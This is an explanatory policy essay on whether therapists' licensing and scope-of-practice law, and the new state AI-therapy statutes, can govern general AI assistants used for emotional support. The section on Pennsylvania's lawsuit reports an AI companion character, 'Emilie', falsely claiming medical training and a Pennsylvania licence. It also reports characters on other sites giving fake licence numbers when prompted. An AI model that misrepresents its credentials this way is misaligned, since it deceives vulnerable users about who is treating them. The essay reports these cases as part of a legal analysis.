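# Scope-of-practice rules as a template for governing AI in mental health

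## Licences, scope of practice and general AI assistants

Scope-of-practice rules set out what the holder of a professional licence may do, for whom, and with how much supervision. In the United States, each state writes its own rules for psychologists, social workers, counsellors and others who treat mental illness and distress. A licensed therapist also has duties to her clients, such as keeping their confidences and referring them elsewhere when they need help she cannot give. If she fails in those duties, the state can take away her licence.

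General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now hold many conversations that resemble parts of a therapist's work, without a licence. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have begun to ask whether the rules for therapists could serve as a template for governing these systems. Some of those rules might apply to an AI system or its developer, perhaps in an altered form, while others may make little sense without a human professional.

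### How a licence works: counsellors in Illinois

A practice act is the state law that defines a profession's work, sets up its licensing board and penalises unlicensed practice. Counsellors in Illinois work under the General Assembly's *Professional Counselor and Clinical Professional Counselor Licensing and Practice Act*, which will lapse on 1 January 2028 unless the legislature renews it. Its stated purpose is to protect the public by setting standards of education, training and experience. It defines counselling broadly as assessing and diagnosing people, planning treatment, and using "treatment interventions" to remedy mental, emotional or behavioural disorders. Clinical counselling also includes psychotherapy "in a professional relationship".

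The act creates two licences. For the lower one, the licensed professional counselor, an applicant needs a master's degree or doctorate in counselling or a related field and must pass one examination. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), in its *Qualifications for Licensure* for that grade, requires no supervised work after the degree. The higher licence, the licensed clinical professional counselor, permits independent practice. Under IDFPR's *Qualifications for Licensure* (2025) for the clinical grade, the minimum for the degree rose from 48 to 60 semester hours in July 2026. Candidates must then complete two years of full-time supervised work, at 1,680 hours a year (3,360 in total), and spend at least half of that time in direct service to clients. Most must then pass both the National Counselor Examination and the National Clinical Mental Health Counselor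 Examination, though a single examination in rehabilitation counselling can replace the pair.

IDFPR's *Professional Experience for Licensure as a Clinical Professional Counselor* requires supervisor and candidate to meet for at least an hour each week, in person or by live video, to review the candidate's counselling and cases. Classroom teaching and peer supervision do not count as supervision. The supervisor carries "full professional responsibility" for the work. Two people, one of them experienced, are therefore accountable for the treatment of a client who sees a candidate.

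A seven-member board advises the department: five counsellors, one academic who trains counsellors and one member of the public. The department decides on discipline, and can reprimand a counsellor, suspend or revoke her licence, or fine her up to $10,000 for each violation. The grounds include gross negligence, abandoning a client and wilfully failing to report suspected child abuse. A supervisor who monitors her trainees poorly also risks discipline. These rules work because a counsellor could lose her livelihood and the benefit of years of training. A language model has neither to lose, which is a problem for any proposal to license the AI system itself.

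### Title, practice and the standard of care

Licensing laws can protect a professional title, the practice itself, or both. Title protection allows only licence holders to use the title, but anyone may do the work under another name. If the practice is protected, people need a licence to do the work, whatever they call themselves. The Illinois act protects both, as the state's association of mental health counsellors, IMHCA, tells applicants. A person without a licence may not use the title "professional counselor" or offer or provide professional counselling. The penalty is again up to $10,000 for each offence.

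The legislature deliberately wrote broad exemptions into the ban on unlicensed practice. Clergy acting as ministers, people who work in self-help groups, and salaried staff of non-profit human services organisations may work without a licence, provided that they do not present themselves as professional counsellors. So may practitioners of "nonregulated professions" that deliver human services. For all these people, the act restricts little more than the use of the title. A priest may hear the same troubles as a counsellor without needing a licence.

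The Illinois General Assembly plainly had human helpers in mind when it wrote those exemptions. The act's definition of a "person" includes corporations, so the ban on unlicensed practice can in principle apply to a company, but the definition does not mention software. Illinois passed a separate law on AI in therapy in 2025.

Scope of practice is also easy to confuse with the standard of care, the level of care against which a court or board judges conduct. Scope concerns whether a counsellor may do something at all, while the standard of care concerns how well she does it. A counsellor with the lower licence who opens her own practice exceeds her scope even if she treats her clients superbly, because the act requires her to work under a supervisor's control and bars her from owning any share of the practice. A fully licensed colleague who treats a depressed client, as her licence allows,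 but overlooks plain signs of a suicide plan has stayed within her scope and probably fallen below the standard of care. The act lists malpractice and practising outside one's scope as separate grounds for discipline.

A study that finds an AI assistant's replies match those of trained therapists is evidence about whether the assistant meets the standard of care, but it does not settle whether the assistant or its maker may offer the service.

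### Three kinds of chatbot

A general assistant is a chatbot built for any task and not designed or marketed specifically for mental health care. Makers of these assistants often say so. For example, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) states that the company did not design its assistant, Claude, to give medical guidance or professional care. A mental-health chatbot is designed or sold to support or treat people's mental health; Woebot is the usual example. A companion chatbot is built to maintain a personal or emotional relationship with its user.

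Researchers draw these lines differently. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with Woebot, as a product marketed for mental health support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) treats Replika as a companion, and reports that its maker counted more than 40 million users in 2025. Replika fits the definition of a companion whatever else its advertising promises, but a regulator who looks mainly at marketing could reasonably classify it as a mental health product. General assistants raise a different problem. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people use them for emotional support even though their developers did not originally design them for it.

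### How many people use them for emotional support

The best evidence on adults comes from two surveys in early 2026. In one of them, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

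A week later KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults more broadly whether they had sought information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool in the past year. Overall, 16% said they had, as did 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Many of these users had looked up symptoms or compared treatments, which is closer to using a search engine than to seeing a therapist. Only 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns with the AI as they might with a companion. That is very close to Pew's one in ten, although the two organisations worded their questions differently, and a tenth of US adults is probably a fair working estimate.

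Young people use chatbots this way more often. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2%, or about 8 million people nationally, had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of the respondents who had done so, 63.3% had told nobody. An earlier survey by the same team, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. The 2026 paper dates that survey to 2024, but the paper that first reported it, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives February and March 2025. If the later date is right, the rise took only about nine months.

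Other surveys report much higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists surveys of general adult samples with results from 24% to 47%, the highest from a survey of 393 participants. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the spread to differences in sampling and in what counts as support. It cites a survey in which 48.7% of 499 adults had used such tools for mental health help, but all 499 said they had a mental health condition, and the researchers had recruited them online without random sampling. Such results give some information about people who are already struggling, but they are a poor guide to the population as a whole.

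None of the surveys measures the use of general assistants separately. McBain and colleagues gave their respondents ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, as examples of chatbots, and did not ask which one people had used. The indirect evidence points towards general assistants. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, while one in ten or fewer used Character.AI. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) is an interview and diary study of US adults who turned to chatbots for their mental or emotional health at least weekly. Users of purpose-built products could take part, but all of the participants used general ones. With only 18 people interviewed, the study cannot give a market share, but its result is consistent with the Pew survey.

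The companies' own data are narrower because they count conversations or weekly users, not people who have ever sought support. Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed it to about 639,000 from distinct users, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, a category that includes careers and money. An earlier Anthropic study, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites, put "affective" conversations, such as those for emotional support or companionship, at 2.9%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that its estimate may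 change materially.

Many people who use AI assistants for their mental health do not also get professional care. In the KFF poll, 42% of these users said they later followed up with a mental health professional, though the margin of error is eight points because the group included only 234 people. Among adults under 30 who had used AI for any health question, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. A rule that made assistants withdraw from such conversations would leave some of these people without any support.

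### The case of Maya

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that participants who scored 10 or more on the PHQ, a standard depression questionnaire, brought more mental-health and interpersonal concerns to ChatGPT than other participants did. They also did so more often at night and in recurring patterns. ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were more supportive, but the researchers found no robust increase in how often it pointed people to professionals.

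Maya is an invented user who represents this group. She is 24, lives in Illinois and writes to a general AI assistant at night. In the first week she describes her low mood, and the assistant leads her through an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to examine the thoughts and habits that contribute to their distress. In the second week she says that she has thought of suicide. In the third she says that her brother-in-law beats his young son, and in the fourth that she will take revenge on him.

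A licensed counsellor would have a different obligation each week, and she would interpret the fourth week in light of what she had heard in the first three. She would need that context because "make him pay" could mean an assault or a call to the police, and the earlier weeks provide most of the evidence about which is meant. An assistant may not have access to the earlier conversations. Even when it does, OpenAI describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, since the signals can be subtle and scattered among ordinary messages.

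### Four questions to ask of every duty

Whether a counsellor's duty could carry over to Maya's assistant, or to the company behind it, depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What harm does the duty prevent?
2. What does it presuppose? It may need a known client, a judgement, a power to act, or someone whom the state can punish.
3. Does the assistant or its maker meet those conditions?
4. What is lost if lawmakers alter the duty to fit?

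The third question names both the assistant and its maker because AI divides between them the roles that a counsellor fills alone. A counsellor knows the client, forms a judgement, acts on it and is punished if she acts badly. In Maya's case, the model is what is available at two in the morning, and its output is the closest thing to a judgement that she will get. Only the company can telephone someone, change the product or pay a fine.

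Under the Illinois act, a counsellor with the lower licence who provides clinical services must give every client her supervisor's name and contact details, probably so that clients are not stuck with a beginner who is making mistakes. The rule depends on a supervisor who reviews the counsellor's cases and is responsible for them, and Maya's assistant has no one in that role. Its maker employs people who test the model and write its policies, but they do not review her case each week. Lawmakers could instead require the company to publish an address for complaints. Unlike the counsellor's client, though, Maya would still have no clinician to contact who already knows her case and has the authority to change her treatment.

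## When a supportive conversation counts as practising therapy

In the first week, Maya's assistant led her through an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy. No licensing board would have taken an interest in a neighbour who did the same over coffee, but one might well have taken an interest in a stranger who did it every Tuesday in a rented office for $150 an hour, even if both used the same words. State legislatures wrote most of their definitions of therapy long before anyone could hold such a conversation with software, and the definitions differ in how much weight they give to what is said.

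### Definitions in older law

California has two relevant laws. *Mental health professionals* (2026), a California Senate committee's analysis of a bill on AI in therapy, summarises the broader one, which is part of the state's rules for doctors. It bars anyone without a certificate from practising "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted", and from diagnosing or prescribing for a mental condition. It also bars them from even advertising such treatment. Offenders face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both.

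The state's psychology law is narrower. It defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to help people function better or to change feelings and behaviour that harm them. Illinois uses the same phrase in its definition of clinical counselling. New York defines mental health counselling mainly by what the counsellor does, which is to evaluate and treat problems of behaviour, emotion, personality or relationships by "verbal or behavioral methods". The model act that the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards publishes for legislatures to copy defines the practice of psychology to include evaluating and modifying human behaviour by psychological methods to improve mental health, whether or not anyone pays for it.

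Some of these definitions, if read literally, cover a great deal of ordinary life. A mother who uses a star chart to stop her son hitting his sister is modifying behaviour by a psychological method. Legislatures relied on context and long lists of exemptions to exclude cases like hers.

### Act, relationship and claim

These statutes use three tests, usually in combination. The act test is whether someone assessed, diagnosed or treated a mental or emotional problem. The relationship test is whether she did so as a professional with a client, in a setting that both understood to be treatment. The claim test depends only on how she described herself or her service. Title protection relies entirely on the claim test. Practice protection starts with the act test, and many states then narrow it by requiring a professional relationship.

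The relationship test largely determines whether a supportive conversation counts as therapy. The California bill, which the Senate committee considered in April 2026, defines "psychotherapeutic communication" to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a person in distress. Most people offer these several times a month. The definition is tolerable only because it is limited to interactions "in a clinical or professional setting".

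The table applies the three tests to five familiar sources of help and to Maya's assistant.

| Source of help | Act | Professional relationship | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sometimes met | Not met | Not met |
| Priest | Often met | Partly met: pastoral, not clinical | Not met |
| Life coach | Met if she works on a client's depression or anxiety | Usually met | Not met if she sells only coaching |
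| Self-help book | Doubtful: the reader applies the method to herself | Not met | Not met if the author's credentials are real |
| Crisis-line volunteer | Probably met: she assesses the risk of suicide | Partly met: an organised service, but brief and often anonymous | Not met |
| Maya's assistant, week 1 | Probably met | Unclear | Not met |

Life coaches are the hardest human case to classify. They charge fees, keep appointments and may see the same client every week for a year. A coach who works on a client's depression differs from an unlicensed therapist in little but her job title. Careful coaches therefore keep to goals and habits, and refer clients who probably have a disorder to someone else.

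The middle column is the difficult one for the assistant. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen point out that chatbot conversations mostly lack the outward signs of treatment. There is no appointment or clinic, a subscription costs the same whatever it is used for, and people use the same chat window for homework. By those signs, Maya has no professional relationship with anybody. Yet she returns night after night with the same trouble, and she may well think of the conversations as treatment. Older law gives little guidance on whether her understanding is enough to establish a professional relationship when no professional shares it.

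### Why clergy, peers and authors are exempt

Most lists of exemptions include clergy. A legislature that tried to license pastoral care would have to decide where prayer ends and counselling begins, and would soon conflict with the constitutional protection of religion. California's psychology law lets ordained clergy do work of a psychological nature as long as they do not present themselves as psychologists. The 2026 bill similarly exempts religious counselling if it is explicitly faith-based and nobody represents it as clinical.

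Peer support is exempt for another reason. It is valuable because the helper has been through the same illness or addiction, and requiring a master's degree would exclude most people with that experience. The California bill describes peers as people with "lived experience" who give encouragement and guidance "without clinical interventions". Crisis lines are given similar leeway. Their volunteers do some of the most serious work in the table, often without a licence, but an organisation trains and supervises them, and a caller in crisis cannot wait for a psychologist.

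Free speech law protects self-help books and advice columns. In 2013 Kentucky's psychology board told John Rosemond, a syndicated newspaper columnist, that his answer to two parents about their teenage son amounted to unlicensed practice. Rosemond sued, and in 2015 a federal judge ruled that the board had violated the First Amendment.

The maker of a general assistant would probably like to compare it to Rosemond's column. The comparison has some force, since his answer also dealt with one family's problem, and this did not turn the column into therapy. But he answered once, in public, where any psychologist could read the advice and object to it. An assistant adjusts an exercise to Maya's replies as she gives them, and nobody else sees the result. The exemption for peers fits even less well, because a language model has no experience of recovery, and the exemption for clergy does not fit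 at all.

Scale also matters. A friend with bad ideas about depression can harm a few people, which is one reason the state can ignore him, but a fault in a widely used model can recur in thousands of conversations on the same night. Legislatures that exempted informal helpers were judging a risk that was small for each helper, so they would need to reassess the risk before extending the exemption to software.

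### The United Kingdom, where most of the work is open to anyone

British law relies almost entirely on the claim test and applies it to only some titles. As of 2025, anyone in the United Kingdom could call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor and treat clients for money. The law reserved certain related titles, including "clinical psychologist", "counselling psychologist" and "art psychotherapist", for people registered with the Health and Care Professions Council. Most other therapists who want a credential join a voluntary register, such as that of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy. A voluntary register can expel a member for misconduct, but the expelled member can lawfully keep practising. Employers such as the National Health Service generally require registration, so the registers have more force there than in private practice.

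In London, then, Maya's assistant would not need an exemption, because no law reserves psychotherapy for licence holders. The law could apply if a chatbot claimed to be a registered doctor, because the Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to wilfully and falsely pretend to be one. Wilfulness would be hard to prove against a company that had not instructed its model to make the claim.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

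On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took a claim of this kind to court when it sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion platform Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with an AI character called Emilie. Working from Harrisburg, he opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and got a large number of characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Emilie also claimed to have studied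 medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in Britain. It said it was licensed in Pennsylvania too, and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The act forbids "any person" to practise medicine, or to attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence. The board can ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone came to harm. Its complaint accuses the company, rather than Emilie, of practising medicine "by allowing" a character to talk with the public while presenting itself as a licensed doctor. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* adds that the state wants a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind the company while the case continues.

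Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues in part that users who have been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would work well against a fraud claim, but it is weaker here because the board does not have to prove that anyone was injured, and the investigator plainly was not. The company needs to establish that a fictional doctor's statements are no more a claim to practise than an actor's lines. The comparison fits poorly because actors do not ask audience members about their symptoms and offer to assess them.

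A second defence may rest on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expects the company to raise it. The defence is partly supported by the fact that a user created Emilie. But the investigator, not Emilie's creator, asked about Pennsylvania, and the company's model generated the licence number in reply. A court could reasonably attribute the character's description to the user and the false number to the company.

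The case appears to have produced no ruling by early December 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later a coalition of state attorneys general gave the bankruptcy court conditions they would want any buyer to meet, including the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or lawyers. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at a price of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Bankruptcy does not normally prevent a state from enforcing its licensing laws, so the board can probably continue its case, although the defendant may no longer run the product.

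Even a complete victory for the board would have limited reach. Pennsylvania's act covers both practising medicine and claiming to practise it, and the Petrie-Flom Center paper interprets the suit as relying only on the claim. The board does not contend that any of Emilie's replies were clinically wrong. Maya's assistant has not claimed a degree or licence, so a ruling on Emilie would not decide its case. If she asked it to play a psychiatrist and it gave a licence number, the board's theory would apply with little change.

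The same authors expect bots that claim credentials to become rare, since companies have good reason to remove them, but the early evidence is less encouraging. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested characters on five other companion and role-play sites about a month after the suit. On all five sites, the characters gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when he prompted them. He had chosen doctor characters or created them by writing a description, so his test shows how easily a user can prompt such a claim, not how often ordinary users meet one.

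### "It does what a therapist does"

If there is no false claim, the case against a general assistant has to rest on what it does. The argument is that the assistant does what a therapist does, that doing so without a licence is unlawful practice, and that its maker is therefore breaking the law. This argument needs four premises, some stronger than others.

The first is that the conversation contains the acts the statutes describe. This is plausible for Maya's first week, since the exercise is a recognised treatment technique. Yet nobody diagnosed her, and people use the same exercise to cope with a bad week at work. The Petrie-Flom Center authors think there is no clear threshold at which conversation becomes therapy, because one exchange can serve as emotional support, diagnosis and therapy at once. A court would find it easier to rule on a month of structured sessions than on a single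 exercise.

The argument also depends on the act alone being enough to count as practising therapy, which is its weakest premise. Where the statute requires a professional relationship, as California's definition of psychotherapy does, the act alone is not enough. Where the statute omits that requirement, the premise is correct under the law as written, but a friend who offers support after reading a book on cognitive behavioural therapy would also be breaking the law. Nobody enforces the law that way. A board that did so only against software would have to explain the difference, and it would probably point to scale or to the company's commercial interest in the conversation.

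There must also be a "person" who practises. A language model is not a person in law, but a company can be, as it is under the Illinois act. It is unsettled whether a company practises through its software as a clinic does through its staff. One argument that it does is that the company trained the model, decides how it responds to distress and earns money from its use. But nobody at the company formed a judgement about Maya or knew that she existed, and practice acts presuppose that somebody did. Pennsylvania's phrase "by allowing" does not address this difficulty. It fits false claims of credentials better than treatment, because a company can forbid such claims across its whole platform, whereas treatment depends on the patient.

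Finally, no exemption may apply. That is probably true of a commercial assistant, unless a court accepts the comparison with self-help.

On this reading the argument fails in states that require a professional relationship, but it remains arguable under broad provisions such as California's ban on treating the sick without a certificate. A California court may soon have to consider a version of it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing, alleging that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication. Setting the dose of a prescription drug is much closer to the core of medicine than a thought exercise is, so the parents could win without making the legal status of Maya's first week any clearer. Rather than wait for the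 courts, Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026), prohibit AI from practising mental or behavioural health care at all.

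## What the state laws on AI therapy forbid

Illinois and Nevada passed their laws within two months of each other in mid-2025. The laws work differently, though both states are often listed as banning AI therapy. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people. Nevada forbids makers from claiming that a chatbot provides professional care and from supplying one programmed to provide it. Most states that have legislated since have either followed Illinois or banned only claims of professional care. Utah, which acted before either state, lets companies offer mental-health chatbots on certain conditions.

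### Illinois reserves the service

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is separate from the counsellors' practice act but depends on the same licences. Its main rule is that no individual, corporation or other entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Only an individual can be a licensed professional under the act, so a company could not comply by seeking a licence for its software.

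The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition wider than the one in the counsellors' practice act, which concerns remedying disorders. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy.

A second set of rules applies to therapists. They may use AI for scheduling and billing. They may also use it to keep notes or find referrals if they take full responsibility for the results. If the AI records or transcribes a session, they need the client's written consent. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication".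 In a "clinical or professional setting", that term covers suggesting a coping strategy or reassuring someone in distress.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation. A therapy chatbot with 5,000 users in Illinois could cost its maker up to $50 million if the department counted each user as a separate violation, or up to $10,000 if it counted the whole product as one.

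### Maya's first week under the Illinois act

On the broadest reading, Maya's assistant provided therapy when it led her through the exercise. The exercise was meant to improve her mood, she did it in Illinois, and no licensed person conducted it. The act's statement of purpose supports this reading, because it lists "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the unqualified providers from whom the public needs protection. But this reading would also count meditation apps, and perhaps yoga teachers, as providing therapy.

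A narrower reading, based on the words "provided to", counts a service as therapy only if its provider supplies it in order to diagnose, treat or improve mental health. The maker of a general assistant supplies it for drafting letters, writing code and many other tasks, and Maya happened to use it for her low mood. Under this reading, the ban would not cover the general assistant but would still cover a mental-health chatbot, even one whose maker calls it a wellness coach. The weakness of this reading is that it applies the test only to the product as a whole. If the department considered each conversation separately, it would find that the exercise's only purpose was to improve Maya's mental health.

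The self-help exemption might protect the assistant even on the broad reading, because anyone can use the assistant and it has not purported to offer therapy. But it is unclear whether a conversation counts as "self-help materials" or an "educational resource". A printed worksheet clearly does, and an assistant that only displayed the worksheet would be hard to distinguish from the paper. An exercise that changes with Maya's answers fits the words less well. A court might also hesitate to accept that any conversation can be self-help material, because a chatbot built to treat depression would then be exempt as long as nobody called it therapy. The law would stop software only from claiming to offer therapy, and would no longer stop it from providing the service.

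The phrase "clinical or professional setting" gives makers little help. It is part of the definition of therapeutic communication, a term the act uses only in its rules for licensed professionals. Maya's bedroom is not a clinical setting, but the ban on unlicensed services has no such limit. At most, the phrase suggests that legislators had professional treatment in mind throughout.

There is also reason to doubt that a court would apply the definitions literally. The act's list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so read literally, the act forbids them to provide psychotherapy in Illinois. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, and probably meant to leave the regulation of doctors to medical law. A court that had to depart from the wording for psychiatrists might well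 do the same for general AI assistants.

For the first week, the narrower reading is probably better, and the act does not apply to the assistant. That could change if Maya asked it to be her therapist and it agreed, or if its maker advertised it as a treatment for anxiety. In either case, the service would purport to be therapy and the self-help exemption would no longer apply.

Under the narrower reading, a counsellor in Chicago would probably break the law if she had a client practise the same exercise with an AI system between sessions, even if she read the transcripts every week, because the AI would be interacting directly with her client. Yet Maya can do the exercise with a general assistant without anyone reading the transcripts.

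### Four states that followed Illinois in 2026

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is the closest copy of the Illinois law. It uses the same categories and corrects at least one mistake. The Illinois law limits administrative support to tasks that "do not involve communication", but then gives drafting communications as an example. Rhode Island's version fixes this by adding the word "therapeutic" before "communication".

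A more important difference is that Rhode Island may allow the Chicago counsellor's plan. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *rhode island joins states regulating ai in healthcare* (2026), the state bars professionals from using AI in direct therapeutic communication only where the patient has no established relationship with a licensed professional. On that reading, a counsellor in Providence could assign the exercise with her client's written consent. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Rhode Island*, omits this qualification and describes a flat ban like the one in Illinois. The Rhode Island General Assembly's own summary fits Nixon Peabody's account better. It describes a requirement for informed consent before AI companion models can assist in therapy sessions, which would be pointless if the models could never take part. Orrick notes that Rhode Island also exempts research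 with patients' consent and AI systems that federal agencies develop.

Vermont made bigger changes. Its law forbids corporations and entities from offering mental health services, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them (Vermont Legislature, 2026). The ban does not mention individuals, so a student who put a therapy chatbot online in her own name would appear to fall outside it, though ordinary licensing law would still apply to her. Vermont also permits services that are part of a study approved by an institutional review board or privacy board, the committees that protect research participants. Illinois has no research exception, so a company that tested an autonomous therapy chatbot on members of the public there would risk a penalty, even though regulators might want the evidence from the test.

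*Side by Side Summary* (McLinn, 2026), which compares two versions of Vermont's bill, shows that legislators also added a requirement for the state's professional regulators to recommend rules for AI in all regulated professions by 15 January 2027.

Maine's LD 2082 has the simplest rule. As the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes it, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice, according to the healthcare trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health in its survey of the year's laws, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots and also restricts how psychologists, counsellors and other licensed providers may use AI. In all these states, as in Illinois, whether the law covers a general assistant depends on how far the definition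 of therapy extends beyond products that their makers offer as therapy.

### Laws against the claim

Tennessee avoided that problem with SB 1580, which forbids people and organisations from developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Idaho enacted a similar rule in the same week of spring 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. An official can enforce such a law with an advertisement or a transcript in which the chatbot is presented as a qualified professional, without having to decide when conversation becomes therapy.

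In Nashville, Maya's assistant could therefore lead her through exercises every night for a year, as long as it did not present itself as a professional. A chatbot that gave terrible advice could do the same, because this type of law protects people from being misled about who or what is treating them and leaves the quality of the help to other laws.

Nebraska's LB 525, which Hooper Lundy & Bookman also describe, differs from Tennessee's law in two ways. It forbids a conversational AI service to represent itself as designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. A chatbot that announced "I am a computer program, built to deliver clinical treatment" might be legal in Tennessee, because it has not claimed to be a professional, but it would violate Nebraska's law. LB 525 also requires any conversational AI service to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person,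 and imposes a specific duty of disclosure to minors. This requirement applies to Maya's assistant whether or not the assistant provides therapy.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, similarly prohibits developers and deployers from using professional terms that imply a licence in an AI system's advertising "or functionality", which covers both what the chatbot writes and how the company sells it. They also may not imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction. If Emilie, the character in the Pennsylvania case, had talked to a Californian in the same way, its description and its claim to hold a licence would probably have been separate violations.

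Requirements to tell users they are talking to AI are spreading fastest through laws on companion chatbots. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with such laws, including Nebraska and Idaho, and list disclosure as a common theme. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The disclosure rule is easy to follow and helps prevent deception, but it does little for people who knowingly chose an AI assistant.

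### Nevada's test of what a system is programmed to do

Nevada's AB 406, in force since 1 July 2025, bars makers of AI systems from stating or implying that a system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that any avatar or persona within it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or similar provider. This wording closely fits characters such as Emilie.

The law also forbids makers from supplying a system in Nevada that is specifically programmed to provide care that would count as professional care if a person provided it. The ban would cover a chatbot programmed to treat depression even if its maker called it a journal. General assistants are probably allowed, because their makers did not program them specifically to provide such care.

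However, "specifically programmed" fits older software better than it fits language models. Programmers who built chatbots ten years ago wrote each therapeutic exercise into them step by step. No one wrote the exercise Maya received; the model learned the method from its training text and produced it because her messages made it relevant. A regulator could still argue that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT for care, because it worked with mental health clinicians on how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. That argument is weak, since teaching a model to recognise danger and suggest a hotline is much less than professional treatment. But if a regulator adopted it, makers would have a reason to do less of the work that makes such conversations safer.

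### Utah permits mental-health chatbots on conditions

Utah's HB 452, which took effect in May 2025, is written on the assumption that people will use these products. It applies to a chatbot that uses generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier represents that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can.

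The "reasonable person" test may bring general assistants within the law even when their makers disclaim any such purpose. About one in ten American adults already uses chatbots for emotional support, which is some evidence of what reasonable people believe about them. A company would answer that using a product for support is different from believing it can treat a condition. This matters less in Utah than in Illinois, because an assistant that falls within Utah's definition can stay in the state if it meets certain conditions.

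Those conditions include limits on selling users' health information and on advertising within the conversation. The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI before the user first uses it, when she returns after more than seven days away, and whenever she asks. Maya writes almost every night, so after the first notice she might not see another for months.

HB 452 also offers makers a defence to liability. To use it, a company must write a safety policy, file it with the state and comply with it. The policy has to set out what the chatbot is for, what it can and cannot do, how licensed therapists take part in developing it, how the company tests it, and how it responds to a user at immediate risk of harm. The company must also keep records about its underlying model and training data.

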